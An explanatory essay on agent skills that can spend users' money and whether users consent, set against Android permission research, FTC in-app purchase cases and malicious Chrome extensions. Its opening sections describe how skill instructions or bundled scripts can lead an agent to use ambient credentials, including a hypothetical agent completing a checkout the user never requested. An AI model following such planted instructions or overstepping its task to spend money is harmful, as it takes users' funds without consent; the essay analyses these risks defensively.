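# Agent skills that can spend money, and whether their users have consented

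## What an agent skill is and how it comes to control money

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads and follows when a task calls for it. An agent here means a language model connected to tools such as a shell (the text interface for running programs), a web browser, an email account and perhaps a payment service. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines such agents as systems that pursue goals over many steps, alternating reasoning with calls to tools. The skill supplies a procedure for using those tools, for instance to fill in a form or buy a plane ticket.

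A person who installs a skill for buying things may hand over financial authority, meaning the practical power to move their money or commit them to pay, without ever being asked to approve it. Whether they have agreed to this depends a good deal on how the skill format works.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Most users find skills through skill hubs, which are public catalogues such as ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsMP. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillsMP alone indexes more than four million skill files. ClawHub is the hub for OpenClaw,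 an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own machine.

### The folder, and what happens after installation

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill's folder, a text file named SKILL.md, which has a short header followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The header must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description, of at most 1,024 characters, of what the skill does and when to use it. Four other fields are optional: a licence, a note on compatibility, free-form metadata, and a line called "allowed-tools". The author may also add scripts for the agent to run, reference documents for it to consult, and templates or data files. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also heavily under-specified. The specification has no dedicated field for spending or for credentials, the secrets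 (a private key, an API key, a login token, card details) that prove a right to act.

The "allowed-tools" line names tools that the agent may use without asking the user, but it does not block other tools. Anthropic states in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that every tool remains callable whatever the line contains, so the line shows very little about what a skill can do. For example, a skill that lists only a file-reading tool can still direct the agent to use the shell, though the user may then see a prompt.

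Installing a skill means copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for it. OpenClaw does this with one command, and an extra option puts the folder where every agent on the machine can load it. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Maliciousness* that installation requires no user approval beyond the copy itself. OpenClaw's documentation page *Skills* does warn users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them.

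The agent then loads skills in three stages. At the start of a session, it receives only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). When the agent selects a skill as relevant to the task, it loads the full SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It loads scripts and reference files last, and only if the instructions call for them.

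Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes what Claude does when a user asks for help with a PDF form. Claude sees from short skill descriptions that a PDF skill exists, runs a shell command to read that skill's SKILL.md, and opens a second file about forms before continuing. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the fields from a form, and Claude can run it without first loading its text. This saves effort with a PDF, but it also means that a script that submits a payment can run before either the user or the model has read it.

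By default, then, the model decides when to use a skill. Claude Code lets the skill's author or the user switch this off, and Anthropic recommends doing so for workflows with side effects, such as deploying software or sending messages. Once loaded, a skill's text tends to stay in the conversation. The Agent Skills guide for developers advises protecting skill instructions when an agent trims older parts of a conversation. It also advises exempting skill folders from file-access prompts, since otherwise every bundled file would bring up a dialog box. Both measures make skills work better, but the exemption also removes a chance for the user to notice that a skill is in use.

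### Borrowed authority

An agent that follows a skill acts with whatever access its session already has, including the files it can open, the sites where the user is signed in, and the keys stored on the machine. Security researchers call this ambient authority, because anything running in the session can use it without presenting a permission of its own. According to Pandey and colleagues, installing a skill allows it to direct the agent but gives it no privilege that the session did not already have. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Agent Skills* that naming a capability in a skill's text does not grant permission to use it.

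The instruction "pay the invoice" does nothing if the agent has no means of paying, but it may move real money if the user has left a bank session open. How much access a skill gets therefore depends on the user's machine as much as on the skill, so a hub cannot state it in a listing. Li and colleagues make a related point about sandboxes, which limit what a program can access. The same SKILL.md may run in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers and with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code. Because the skill never had to state what it needs, neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a given sandbox is adequate.

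In OpenClaw, for example, a user can store an API key (a string that identifies a caller to an online service) for a particular skill. When a run starts, OpenClaw places the key in the environment of the host process and leaves it there until the run ends. Although the settings file assigns the key to one skill, another skill's script can in principle read it during the run if the script is started from the same process. A skill's author can list the keys it requires in OpenClaw's part of the metadata, but OpenClaw uses that list only to decide whether to load the skill, not to restrict access to the keys.

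*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the standard account of how borrowed authority goes wrong. It tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write to files in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. It would also write debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing information. The request would have failed if the compiler had been using only the user's authority.

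Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from both the user and the system but no way to specify which it was using for each task. Checking file names would not have fixed the problem, because users sometimes had good reason to send output to that directory. Hardy proposed using a capability, a single token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have had the compiler write output to it.

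An agent can be in the same position as the compiler. For example, a user who is signed in to a travel site, with a card on file, asks an agent to find a cheap flight. An installed travel skill includes the step "hold the best fare by completing checkout", so the agent completes the checkout. The site has no reason to refuse, because the customer is signed in and the card is valid. The user asked for a search, but the agent used the user's authority to make a purchase that the skill's author had written in.

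Hardy also mentioned a related problem, the Trojan horse, in which a program abuses the authority its user gives it by running it. Skills can cause either problem. A bundled script that quietly charges the card is a Trojan horse, and thieves have published skills on the hubs. Prose that leads the agent to charge the card makes the agent a confused deputy, and whoever wrote it may have meant no harm. The second case is harder for the question of consent, because a search for malicious code would find nothing.

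Under a formal safeguard stated by Badhe and colleagues, a skill may activate only if the session permits every tool the skill declares (T_s ⊆ T_permitted). The flight example satisfies this condition and the purchase still goes through, because the skill declares the browser, the session permits it, and the rule doesn't restrict what the browser is used for. A shell allows a wider range of actions than a browser, and half of the 6,309 listings that Pandey and colleagues examined showed evidence of being able to use a shell.

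Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" in which a single approval gives a skill lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections. That is a fair description of some set-ups, but Claude Code separates a skill's permissions from its instructions. The tools a skill pre-approves lose that status when the user sends the next message, while the skill's instructions remain in the conversation and continue to influence the agent. Whether the agent's next action brings up a permission prompt then depends on the user's own settings.

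Earlier add-ons for language models were more restricted than skills. A ChatGPT plugin, in 2023 and 2024, offered a fixed list of typed operations, ran on its provider's server, and had to pass a review before publication. Users switched it on for one conversation at a time. The Model Context Protocol, a standard released in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools, kept the typed operations but dropped the required review. Skills replaced the typed operations with prose instructions that can cover anything the agent is able to do.

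### Five ways to reach money

A skill needs a credential to spend money, either one the user connects for that purpose or one the session can already access. Connecting one can take a minute. In a setup that Base, a blockchain network, describes for developers, one command installs a group of wallet skills, and the user signs in with a code sent by email. After that, the user can send ten USDC (digital tokens worth about a dollar each) by typing a request.

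Some credentials allow much more damage than others. The table shows the usual terms, but individual banks, card issuers and wallet services set their own.

| Credential | What it permits | How the user revokes it | Whether a payment can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved card details | Purchases wherever a merchant accepts the card, up to its limit, unless the issuer demands a further check | Delete the saved card; ask the issuer to block or replace it | Often, through a refund or a dispute with the issuer |
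| API key for a wallet service | Any transaction the service lets that key request | Delete or replace the key at the service | Not after the blockchain confirms it, unless the recipient sends the money back |
| Private key (the secret that signs for a wallet) | Everything the wallet can do, with all the funds in it | No revocation; the user must move the funds to a new wallet | Same as above |
| Limited on-chain permission (a rule the blockchain itself enforces) | Transfers of a named token up to a set amount, sometimes until a set date | Send a cancelling transaction to the blockchain | Same as above, though the cap bounds the loss |
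| Bank or exchange login token | Whatever the session or token covers: viewing, trading, transferring, withdrawing | Sign out everywhere, or withdraw access in the account settings | Varies; banks can recall some transfers, while trades and crypto withdrawals are usually final |

The private key is the most dangerous thing to leave where an agent can find it. Base warns developers against letting an agent generate its own key, because the key then appears in the conversation, where logs or intermediate software can leak it, and anyone who obtains it can permanently take all the funds. A wallet service keeps the key on its own infrastructure, and the agent requests transactions without ever seeing it. This protects well against theft of the key but much less against misuse, because a skill that directs the agent doesn't need the key to have the agent request a transfer. For one of the services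 it lists, Base also tells users to open a dedicated account and keep the agent's wallet separate from their own. This is a cruder safeguard, but it limits the loss to what the user has put in.

Saved cards have the most generous rules on reversing payments and are probably the most likely to be ambient. Someone who stored a card in a browser years ago did it to save typing at checkout, but an agent that now drives that browser can use the card too. The limited on-chain permission is at the other extreme. It is the closest of the five to Hardy's capability because it allows exactly what it names.

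Deleting the skill's folder does not remove these credentials. The API key remains valid at the wallet service, and the card stays saved in the browser. In Claude Code, instructions already loaded can also remain for the rest of the conversation.

### Agreeing to it

Meaningful consent to financial authority has four conditions, much the same as those that medicine and data-protection law apply to consent generally. Users must know what they are granting. The grant must specify the account, the amount, the recipients and the duration. Users must have a real chance to refuse before the money moves, without losing something unrelated. They must also be able to withdraw consent later without more effort than an ordinary person would make.

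A user could give such consent at four moments, the points of consent:

1. Installing the skill. The user sees a name, a description and whatever the hub adds. The scope is indefinite here, because it depends on what the user's own session can reach.
2. Connecting a credential. The user pastes in a key, signs in to a wallet or saves a card. Money is plainly in view, but a credential that was already there skips this step, and a credential connected for one skill may serve another.
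3. Setting a standing permission, an approval given once that covers later actions without asking again. It can be narrow, such as a weekly cap, or as wide as leave to run any shell command.
4. Approving one payment. The user can see an amount and a payee, so the scope is as definite as it ever gets. The price is an interruption every time.

The pre-approval field doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because it works as a short-lived standing permission, but the skill's author writes it and the user may never open the file.

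A user may meet only the first of these moments. Someone with a card saved in the browser and a permissive shell setting can install a shopping skill and never be asked another question about money. Some users may not meet even the first, because skills also travel inside code repositories, and a programmer who downloads someone else's project may receive its skills too. Agent Skills suggests that developers load these only after the user has marked the project folder as trusted, but this is optional and agents differ. Claude Code applies the pre-approvals in a project's skills even when it runs unattended in a folder that the user has never trusted, and Anthropic tells users to review those pre-approvals before starting it there.

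## App stores, 2008 to 2023: permission lists and purchases without consent

Smartphone makers had to decide how users would agree to what a stranger's software could do with their devices and money, an earlier version of the problem that skills pose. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and Google's Android Market followed that October. Both companies handled permissions and purchases separately. The phone's operating system enforced permissions, which governed an app's access to things like the camera, contacts and text messages, and the store's billing system controlled purchases, usually with a password. In the early versions of both systems, users agreed once and that agreement covered many later actions. Security researchers and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, have documented the resulting problems in detail.

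### Android's list at installation

Apple reviewed apps before publishing them. Google did not, and relied on permissions to warn users about invasive apps, as Felt, Ha and colleagues explain in *Android Permissions* (2012). Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions, and each app came with a file in which its developer declared the ones it needed. After pressing "Download", the user saw a final page that listed these permissions under larger category headings, and could tap one for more detail. The user had to accept them all or cancel the installation, and Android did not ask again afterwards.

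The permission list restricted what an app could do, which the "allowed-tools" line in a skill does not. An app that had not declared the permission to send text messages, for example, could not send any. The system checked permissions in a separate process that the app did not control, so an app could not avoid the check by changing its own code. Developers therefore gained nothing from under-declaration (stating less access than the software can use), because the app would not work. They could still over-request, because asking for too much access only made the list longer.

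*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) introduced Stowaway, a tool for measuring how often apps request permissions they cannot use. Stowaway works out the largest set of permissions an app's code could use and compares it with the set the app requests. Google's documentation gave permission requirements for only 78 methods (the operations an app can call), so the researchers altered Android 2.2 to log every permission check and ran automated tests on it. They found 1,259 methods that needed a permission. Stowaway flagged about a third of 940 apps as requesting at least one permission they could not use. A manual review of 40 of the apps put the tool's rate of false warnings at 7%.

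Most of the unnecessary requests seemed to come from developers' confusion. Among the over-requesting apps whose code Stowaway could fully trace, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. Developers copied bad advice from message boards, or left in a permission they had used for testing. Some asked for permissions that only another program needed. For example, an app can open the phone's dialler, a deputy in Hardy's sense, and leave it to place the call, so that only the dialler needs the calling permission. Of the apps that requested the calling permission unnecessarily, 44% used the dialler in this way.

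Felt and colleagues also noted an incentive to over-request on purpose. Android would not update an app automatically if the new version asked for more permissions than the old one. A developer who expected to need a permission next year could avoid the interruption by requesting it now. The rule existed to renew the user's consent when an app's powers grew, and it rewarded developers for collecting the consent early. (Browser extensions had their own version of this problem with updates.)

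### Who read the list

Felt and several of the same colleagues then tested whether the list informed users. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements. Respondents said what they had looked at before their last download, then answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, drawn at random from a set of eleven. A month later the researchers met 25 other users in a coffee shop and asked them to install a coupon app on their own phones while describing what they were doing. To avoid prompting them, the researchers did not mention permissions or say that they were security researchers.

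In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions, and almost the same share of laboratory participants did so (4 of 24, or 17%). The laboratory figure excludes one participant who had never completed an installation without help. Ten of the 24 didn't know that the page listed permissions. Another ten knew but didn't look, and three of them volunteered that they used to look but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings at the time, so habituation is a likely explanation.

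Comprehension was worse. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three survey questions got them all right, which is the 3% that later writers often quote. That figure slightly understates comprehension, because an answer counted as correct only if the respondent ticked every right option and no wrong one. Just over half of all answers included at least one correct option. But the results on money were poor even under looser scoring. Android listed the permission to place calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". When asked what it allowed, 30 people chose placing phone calls and 27 chose charging purchases to their credit card, which it did not allow.

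In the laboratory study, Felt and colleagues had each participant read out the permissions of an app they used, then asked whether the app could send text messages without the participant's knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Four had apps with permission to send text messages, and three of them said the app could not. A few minutes earlier, one of those three had asked what the permission meant and correctly repeated the explanation.

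Eleven people made the opposite mistake and thought their app could do something it could not. One of them, who had some experience as an Android developer, did not know whether Android had a separate permission for texting, so he assumed that other items on the list included it. To know what an item on any list of permissions leaves out, a user has to know the other items, and Android's 134 permissions are too many to remember.

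The laboratory sample was small and local, but two differently recruited groups gave similar results, which makes the low attention figure hard to dismiss. Five of the 25 laboratory participants had noticed permissions at some point and also understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues thought such a minority might protect other users by writing critical reviews, and 22 of the 25 read reviews before installing. A permission list that few people read may therefore do some good if those few understand it, the rest listen to them, and the list is accurate. Android's list was accurate in the sense that mattered because the system enforced it.

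### Text messages that cost money

One permission on the list, to send text messages, let an app spend the user's money. Texting a premium-rate number adds a charge to the sender's phone bill, and the network passes part of the money to whoever rents the number. Broadcasters used such numbers for voting, and ringtone sellers used them to take payment. A fraudster could rent one and publish an app that looked like a game or a media player and requested this permission. Once the user had accepted the list, the app could text the number as often as its author liked. The user entered no card details or password and saw no price. If the app could also receive messages, it could intercept the network's confirmation before the user saw it. In August 2010, the security company Kaspersky described the first known Android program of this kind, a fake media player that texted premium numbers in Russia.

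The permission was too broad. An app needed the same permission to text a friend as to text a premium number, so users who accepted it allowed both ordinary texts and open-ended charges. The permission did not specify an amount, recipient or end date. Its heading mentioned cost but also covered phone calls, and one of the laboratory participants thought it referred only to calls and internet data.

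Google addressed the problem in Android 4.2, at the end of 2012, by adding a second check at the moment of payment. If an app tried to text a short number that might carry a charge, the system held the message and asked the user whether to send it. From 2019 Google also restricted text-message permissions in its store, mainly to apps the user had chosen as their default for messaging. Apple had avoided the problem by never letting ordinary apps send texts on their own. An iPhone app can fill in a message, but the user has to press "send".

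Fraudsters adapted by using web pages that add a subscription to the phone bill. In 2022, Microsoft's security researchers described how an app used in this fraud switches the phone from Wi-Fi to mobile data, opens the subscription page out of sight, presses the confirmation button and reads the one-time code the network sends. A confirmation step offers little protection if the software it is meant to restrain can complete it. Here, the network receives every sign of consent it requires without the user seeing any of the process.

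### Asking at the moment of use

Apple's iOS took a different approach from the start. It asked about location when an app first tried to use it, and later did the same for contacts, photos and other data. Google adopted this model in Android 6.0, released in 2015, for the permissions it calls "dangerous". A request at the time of use is better than a list because someone who has just tapped "find restaurants near me" can see why the app wants their location, and can refuse without giving up the whole app.

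But the user answers only once, at the first request, and that answer covers every later use. For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android that logged each attempt by an app to reach a protected resource. The participants used these as their main phones for a week. The phones recorded 27 million attempts, more than 100,000 per person per day. In three quarters of cases the user had no sign that the app was running, and 60% of the attempts came while the screen was off.

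When the participants returned the phones, the researchers showed them screenshots from moments when an app had used one of twelve sensitive permissions. Participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. The most common reason was that the app did not seem to need the access for what it was doing. One participant said, "It wasn't doing anything that needed my current location." Participants would also have blocked more of the requests from apps they could not see (43%) than from visible ones (29%).

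Wijesekera and colleagues then looked at cases where the same person had judged the same app's use of the same permission twice. A system that asked once and reused the answer would have been right 51.3% of the time. This is close to chance, since two unrelated answers from a group that blocks 35% of requests would agree roughly 55% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). Agreement rose to 83.5% when the app was either visible both times or invisible both times. People's answers were therefore fairly stable within a situation, and a prompt on first use failed because it applied an answer from one situation to another.

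Asking every time was impractical because apps requested the twelve permissions 213 times an hour on average. The researchers proposed asking once for each combination of app, permission and visibility, which they estimated would have produced about 34 prompts in the first week and fewer after that. Their evidence is limited because participants judged past requests, with nothing at stake, and few permissions other than location came up often. Frequency is also a much weaker objection to asking about every payment. Apps on these phones sent about eight text messages per person per day, compared with thousands of location checks, and most people make fewer than eight payments a day.

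Both systems have since moved towards narrower permissions. Users can now allow an app to access their location only while it is in use, or only once, and Android offers the same choices for the camera and microphone. Android withdraws permissions from apps unused for some months, and iOS periodically reminds users that an app has been tracking their location in the background. Android grants low-risk permissions, such as internet access, without asking. Apple requires developers to explain each sensitive request in the prompt. Wijesekera and colleagues cite earlier research by Tan and others, which found that iOS users were more likely to agree to a request that included an explanation. This finding doesn't show that the explanations helped users understand what they were agreeing to.

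Neither Apple nor Google made spending from the user's stored card one of these permissions. An app that sells something through the store has to open a purchase screen that the company controls, and the store takes the payment. The FTC had a large influence on the current form of that screen.

### One password and fifteen minutes

An in-app purchase is a charge that a user incurs inside an app after installing it, often for virtual coins or berries in a free game. Many of these games were for children, who played on a parent's device with the parent's card already attached to the account. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2014), a law firm's newsletter, the FTC dated Apple's problem to at least 2011. At that time, downloading new software opened a 15-minute period in which anyone holding the device could run up unlimited in-app charges. *The Washington Post* reported this in February 2011,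 and Apple quickly changed its operating system to ask for a password at the in-app purchase itself.

The FTC alleged in January 2014 that when a parent entered that password to approve one purchase, Apple also allowed unlimited further purchases for the next 15 minutes without telling the parent. In September 2013 Apple had moved the password prompt ahead of the "buy" button. However, Kelley Drye's *Apple to Pay at Least $32.5 Million in Refunds* notes that the phone still stored the password for 15 minutes, and that neither prompt mentioned that the account holder would be charged. In effect, the parent had given a child, who might well be unable to read, standing permission to spend with no limit on the amount.

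Apple settled, and the final order, which the FTC (2014) approved that March, gave it until the end of the month to start obtaining express, informed consent before billing for in-app purchases. Apple also had to refund at least $32.5 million for charges by children that were accidental or that the account holder had not authorised, and to tell everyone it had billed for an in-app purchase how to claim a refund. If claims came to less than $32.5 million within a year, Apple would pay the difference to the FTC. *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* (2014) presented the case as an application of the long-standing rule that a company may not charge people for purchases they did not authorise, whether in a shop, on a website or on a phone.

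One of the four commissioners voting, Joshua Wright, dissented. Ad Law Access' *Apple to Pay at Least $32.5 Million in Refunds* (2014) reports that he did so because the billing practice affected a tiny percentage of Apple's customers. Wright also thought that the FTC was overriding a reasonable design choice, since most people who bought two songs in a row were glad not to type a password twice. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, told staff that the company had already emailed 28 million customers to offer refunds, sent postcards to parents when emails bounced, and received 37,000 claims. That is about one claim for every 750 emails, but it is weak evidence that Apple had wrongly charged few people, since a parent who never noticed a 99-cent item on a statement would have had no reason to reply.

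Google settled a similar case in September 2014. At first, its store billed for in-app purchases without asking for a password. From 2012 it asked for one, but the prompt gave no details of the charge, and once the password was entered, further purchases didn't require it for 30 minutes. Google agreed to refund at least $19 million. Hunton Andrews Kurth, a law firm, puts the combined refunds required by the Apple and Google settlements at over $50 million. Because both companies settled, no court had yet ruled on the FTC's legal claims.

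### Amazon's defence

Amazon refused to settle, so its case produced the fullest account of how such a system came about, along with a judge's reasoning about consent. The FTC explained when it sued that users had to link their device to an Amazon account, which usually had a credit card on file, before installing anything from Amazon's Appstore. Linking the account connected a credential, and for the first few months after in-app purchases began in November 2011, a child could then charge the card without any further check.

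The FTC (2014) describes what happened next. Within weeks, an internal message called the situation a "near house on fire". In March 2012 Amazon began to require a password for single charges over $20, but not for smaller charges, however many there were. An employee remarked that customers would find it "much easier to get upset" about a $99 purchase than a $20 one. In early 2013 Amazon added a password for some other charges, but entering it once often allowed more purchases without a password for 15 minutes to an hour, which Amazon did not disclose. Amazon did not start asking for informed consent on its newer devices until June 2014, shortly before the FTC voted to sue. It kept 30% of every in-app charge. One mother reported $358.42 in charges by her daughter. In one game, *Ice Age Village*, the screen where children spent their coins and acorns looked much like the one that sold more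 for real money, in bundles costing up to $99.99.

In April 2016 a federal court in Seattle ruled for the FTC against Amazon without a trial. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Amazon contested all three parts of this test, and the FTC's commentary on the ruling quotes the judge's answers.

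Amazon pointed to its refunds to dispute that customers had been injured. It had said before the lawsuit that it had already refunded parents who complained. The judge replied that this accounted only for the people who complained, and that many customers had probably never learned of a purchase. The judge also counted the hours that others spent getting their money back as an injury. Amazon argued that customers could have avoided the charges, because a reasonable person would spot the risk and take precautions. The judge found that most people did not know in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them, and had no reason to expect charges in an app labelled "FREE". The page did carry the words "In-App Purchasing", which linked to an explanation, but they were in small type and nothing showed that they were a link.

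Amazon's last argument, which most designers of payment systems would also make, was that customers like a seamless purchase, so leaving out the password did them a service. The judge accepted that they might prefer it, but reasoned that a clear notice and a request for authorisation at the start were compatible with a smooth purchase. They might even have been smoother than Amazon's own password prompts, which appeared unpredictably. This seems right, but every prompt still makes some people abandon a purchase they wanted, so the stores had a commercial reason to keep prompts few, in addition to customers' convenience. In essence, the judge ruled that the seller could not make that trade-off for customers without telling them.

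Manne (2016), in *FTC v Amazon*, noted that Amazon also won summary judgment on a significant part of the case, the FTC's request for an injunction. The court considered an injunction unnecessary because, according to a commentary on Mondaq, Amazon's prompts by June 2014 clearly informed customers about the charges and the scope of their consent. The court also rejected the FTC's request for a $26.5 million payment as excessive and told Amazon to notify the affected customers instead (*Judge: Amazon to reimburse customers for in-app buys by kids*, 2016). Both sides dropped their appeals in 2017. The FTC (2017) then announced that more than $70 million in charges from November 2011 to May 2016 might qualify for refunds, which customers could claim online until May 2018.

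Refunds on this scale were possible only because the stores billed centrally. Apple, Google and Amazon each knew which accounts they had charged and when, had an email address for almost all of them, and had kept a share of the money. A person who lost money to a premium text message had to complain to a phone company, and the recipient of the money might be abroad and hard to trace. The system that let a child spend with one tap also kept a record good enough to reverse the purchase. That counts in the stores' favour, although, as the judge said, it did not prevent the harm. Payments made outside such a system may leave no such record.

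### One button in *Fortnite*

The FTC's later case against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, concerned purchases that involved hardly any act of consent. *Fortnite* is free to play, but players buy outfits and dances for their characters with a virtual currency called V-Bucks. The FTC alleged in December 2022 that Epic saved a customer's card by default at the first purchase and, until 2018, let children buy more V-Bucks by pressing buttons, with no action by the cardholder. Players could then spend the V-Bucks with a single press and no confirmation. They bought items while trying to wake the game from sleep mode, while it was loading, or by pressing the button next to the preview button.

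The FTC called these layouts dark patterns, meaning designs that lead people into choices they did not intend. It said that Epic had received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges and had made its cancellation and refund options hard to find. It also said that Epic had locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies, so someone who contested one payment could lose everything they had bought before. Locking accounts in this way fails the condition that users should be able to refuse a payment without losing something unrelated.

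Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds, and separately $275 million over children's privacy. The FTC made the billing order final in March 2023. It bars Epic from charging people through dark patterns or without their affirmative consent, and from locking accounts because their owners disputed a charge. Epic said publicly that its practices had been common in the games industry for years and that expectations had changed. By then it had introduced instant cancellation and self-service refunds, and required players to hold down the purchase button.

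### Consent to later charges

The FTC's order *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2014) gives the most exact definition in these cases of informed consent to a charge. It requires an affirmative act by someone who has the option to refuse, close in time to both the activity that costs money and a clear disclosure. For a single charge, Apple must disclose the activity, the amount and the account it will bill. For future charges, it must disclose the account, the scope of the consent, including how long it lasts and which apps and devices it covers, and how to revoke it, with an immediate way of doing so.

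The FTC therefore did not object to one request for consent covering many later purchases, as long as the company told the account holder. A 15-minute window is lawful under this definition if the account holder knows about it and can close it, and Apple has continued to offer one as a setting. The order does not require the user to set a maximum amount in advance, a notable gap for anyone who wants to apply the same standard to software that shops by itself.

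This standard governs only Apple's in-app charges, but it is also useful for judging permissions. Android's installation page put the disclosure directly in front of users and let them refuse. For premium texts, however, it didn't say how many messages the app might send, to whom, or for how long. The experiments of 2011 make it doubtful that a fuller page would have helped much, since most people did not read the one they had. Prompts at the time of use got people's attention when the request made sense, but the permission lasted too long. If users agreed while a map was open on the screen, their permission still applied when the phone was in a pocket.

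Better disclosure alone would not fix the problem in *Fortnite*. If one button both moves through a menu and spends money, a press is not evidence that the player meant to buy anything, however clearly the screen displays the price. Because the player's card was saved, an accidental press could charge it immediately. Holding the button down takes very little effort, and it is difficult to do by accident while trying to wake the console.

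## Browser extensions, 2009 to 2025: broad access and silent updates

A browser extension is a program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or filling in passwords. It resembles an agent skill more closely than a phone app does, because it works on sites where the user is already signed in, including shops and banks. When Google introduced extensions to Chrome in 2009, it required developers to declare what access they needed, limited extensions to that access, and warned users about the riskier kinds at installation. Users consented once, and developers could change the code afterwards.

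### A permission system for honest mistakes

In 2010, Firefox extensions ran with the user's full privileges, so they could read any file the user could and start other programs. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less access. The paper dealt mainly with well-meaning developers who write faulty code that a malicious website can exploit. It proposed a design, which Chrome adopted, that gives each extension only the privileges it declares, splits it into parts with different powers, and isolates those parts from web pages and the browser.

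A Chrome extension declares its privileges in a file called the manifest. API permissions cover browser functions, such as reading cookies, and host permissions name the websites where the extension may use them. The manifest can also list content scripts, which are code that runs inside the pages of particular sites. As on Android, the system blocks any access the developer has not declared. Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2009) gives the example of Gmail Checker, an extension whose manifest listed only Gmail, so an attacker who took it over would gain no access to the user's bank.

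Adam Barth, who wrote that post, also explained that the design could not stop a malicious developer, because an extension that records passwords to steal them does much the same thing as one that records them for the user's convenience. Google would instead rely on its gallery, where it expected malicious extensions to earn poor reputations and attract few users, and would remove any it found. *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (Carlini, Felt and Wagner, 2012) likewise treated malicious extensions as a separate problem that needed completely different defences.

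### "Read and change all your data"

Many extensions need to work on sites their developers cannot name in advance. An ad blocker has to run wherever there are advertisements, and a grammar checker wherever people type. Their manifests therefore use patterns that match every web address, and Chrome warns that the extension can "read and change all your data" on the websites the user visits. *Hulk* (Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues, 2014) found that 12,472 of 48,332 extensions, about a quarter, had a content script that ran on every unencrypted web page. Nearly as many had one that ran on every encrypted page.

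On a bank's website, such an extension can read the balance and the list of payees, log keystrokes, and copy a password before the browser encrypts it. It can also change the page. If the user fills in a transfer to a landlord, the extension can submit a different account number while leaving the landlord's on the screen. Its requests carry the user's login cookies, and Kapravelos and colleagues note that these requests are indistinguishable from those of the bank's own page. The customer may notice the switch if the bank sends the payee and amount to their phone for confirmation, but not if it sends only a six-digit code, which they would type into the altered page.

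The permission covers all of this. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, tells security researchers in its FAQ that an extension's ability to read passwords or email is usually not a bug if the user granted the access. The permission warning is accurate, but it is the same for a grammar checker as for an extension that steals data, and it does not mention money.

Extension developers also have a stronger incentive than Android developers did to request more permissions than they need, because if an update requires a permission with a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees.

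### How many extensions were malicious

Kapravelos and colleagues built Hulk to run extensions and watch what they did, because reading an extension's code could miss code it downloaded later. Some extensions act only when a page contains a particular element, such as a password box, so Hulk used "HoneyPages", which created whatever element the extension looked for. It also fed the extension simulated visits to a million web addresses, to trigger code that ran only on particular sites. They tested 47,940 extensions from the Chrome Web Store and 392 that other Windows programs had installed.

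Hulk labelled 130 extensions as malicious and 4,712 as suspicious. The suspicious group was large mainly because Hulk flagged any extension that injected code from an outside server, which many honest developers did. Among the clearer cases, 39 stole passwords from forms and 56 stopped the user from uninstalling them. These counts are probably too low, since Hulk could miss code triggered only by a certain date, country or signed-in account.

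The researchers also found extensions that earned money without taking it from the user. Split Screen, with 52,000 users, displayed two tabs side by side and secretly altered visits to Amazon and other shops so that its developer collected a commission on purchases. Users probably paid the same price as before, so they had little reason to notice. An extension's permissions were a poor guide to its behavior, because malicious and suspicious extensions requested much the same permissions as benign ones.

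*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal et al., 2015) reports that Google identified 9,523 malicious extensions over three years, nearly 10% of everything developers submitted. Hulk's share was about 0.3%, but Hulk mostly tested extensions left in the store after Google's removals, and labelled them malicious only for behaviour it could observe directly. The paper credits Google's detection system, WebEval, with catching 96.5% of malicious extensions. Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation. Fewer than 100 malicious extensions escaped early detection, yet they reached more than 50 million users. Jagpal and colleagues concluded that the criminals made money mostly from web traffic and tracking, and seldom from banking theft.

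*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) is the broadest recent census. It uses daily records of the store from July 2020 onwards and counts 124,094 extensions available in February 2023. Between July 2020 and May 2023, Google removed 10,426 extensions for containing malware. These had 280 million users in total, counting anyone with several of them more than once.

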